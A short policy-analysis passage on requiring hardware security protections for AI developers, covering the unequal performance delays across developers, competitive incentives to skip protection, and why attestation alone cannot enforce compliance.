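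A common rule would burden developers unequally. At sixfold yearly gains, a 5% loss would delay one developer by 10 days, while a 35% loss would delay another by 88. The second developer would have a strong reason to tune its software, which is desirable, but also to oppose the rule or seek an exemption. Developers that use other chips might face a different slowdown or have no suitable protection to switch on. Rivals in countries without the rule would gain 10 days on the first developer and 88 on the second.

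Rules matter less when protection delays a developer only slightly. A developer that skips protection to gain 10 days gains less than the usual gap between competitors and risks losing its whole lead to theft. If skipping protection would gain 88 days, the temptation is much greater. Engineering work that shortens the delay for one developer therefore also makes a rule easier to agree on and keep.

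Enforcement would be difficult. A regulator could not rely on attestation reports alone to prove compliance, because the company being checked has physical access to its own servers, which is what the TEE.fail attack requires. Inspectors would also have to visit data centres, check that the machines were intact and establish that the company had no unreported copies of the model elsewhere.
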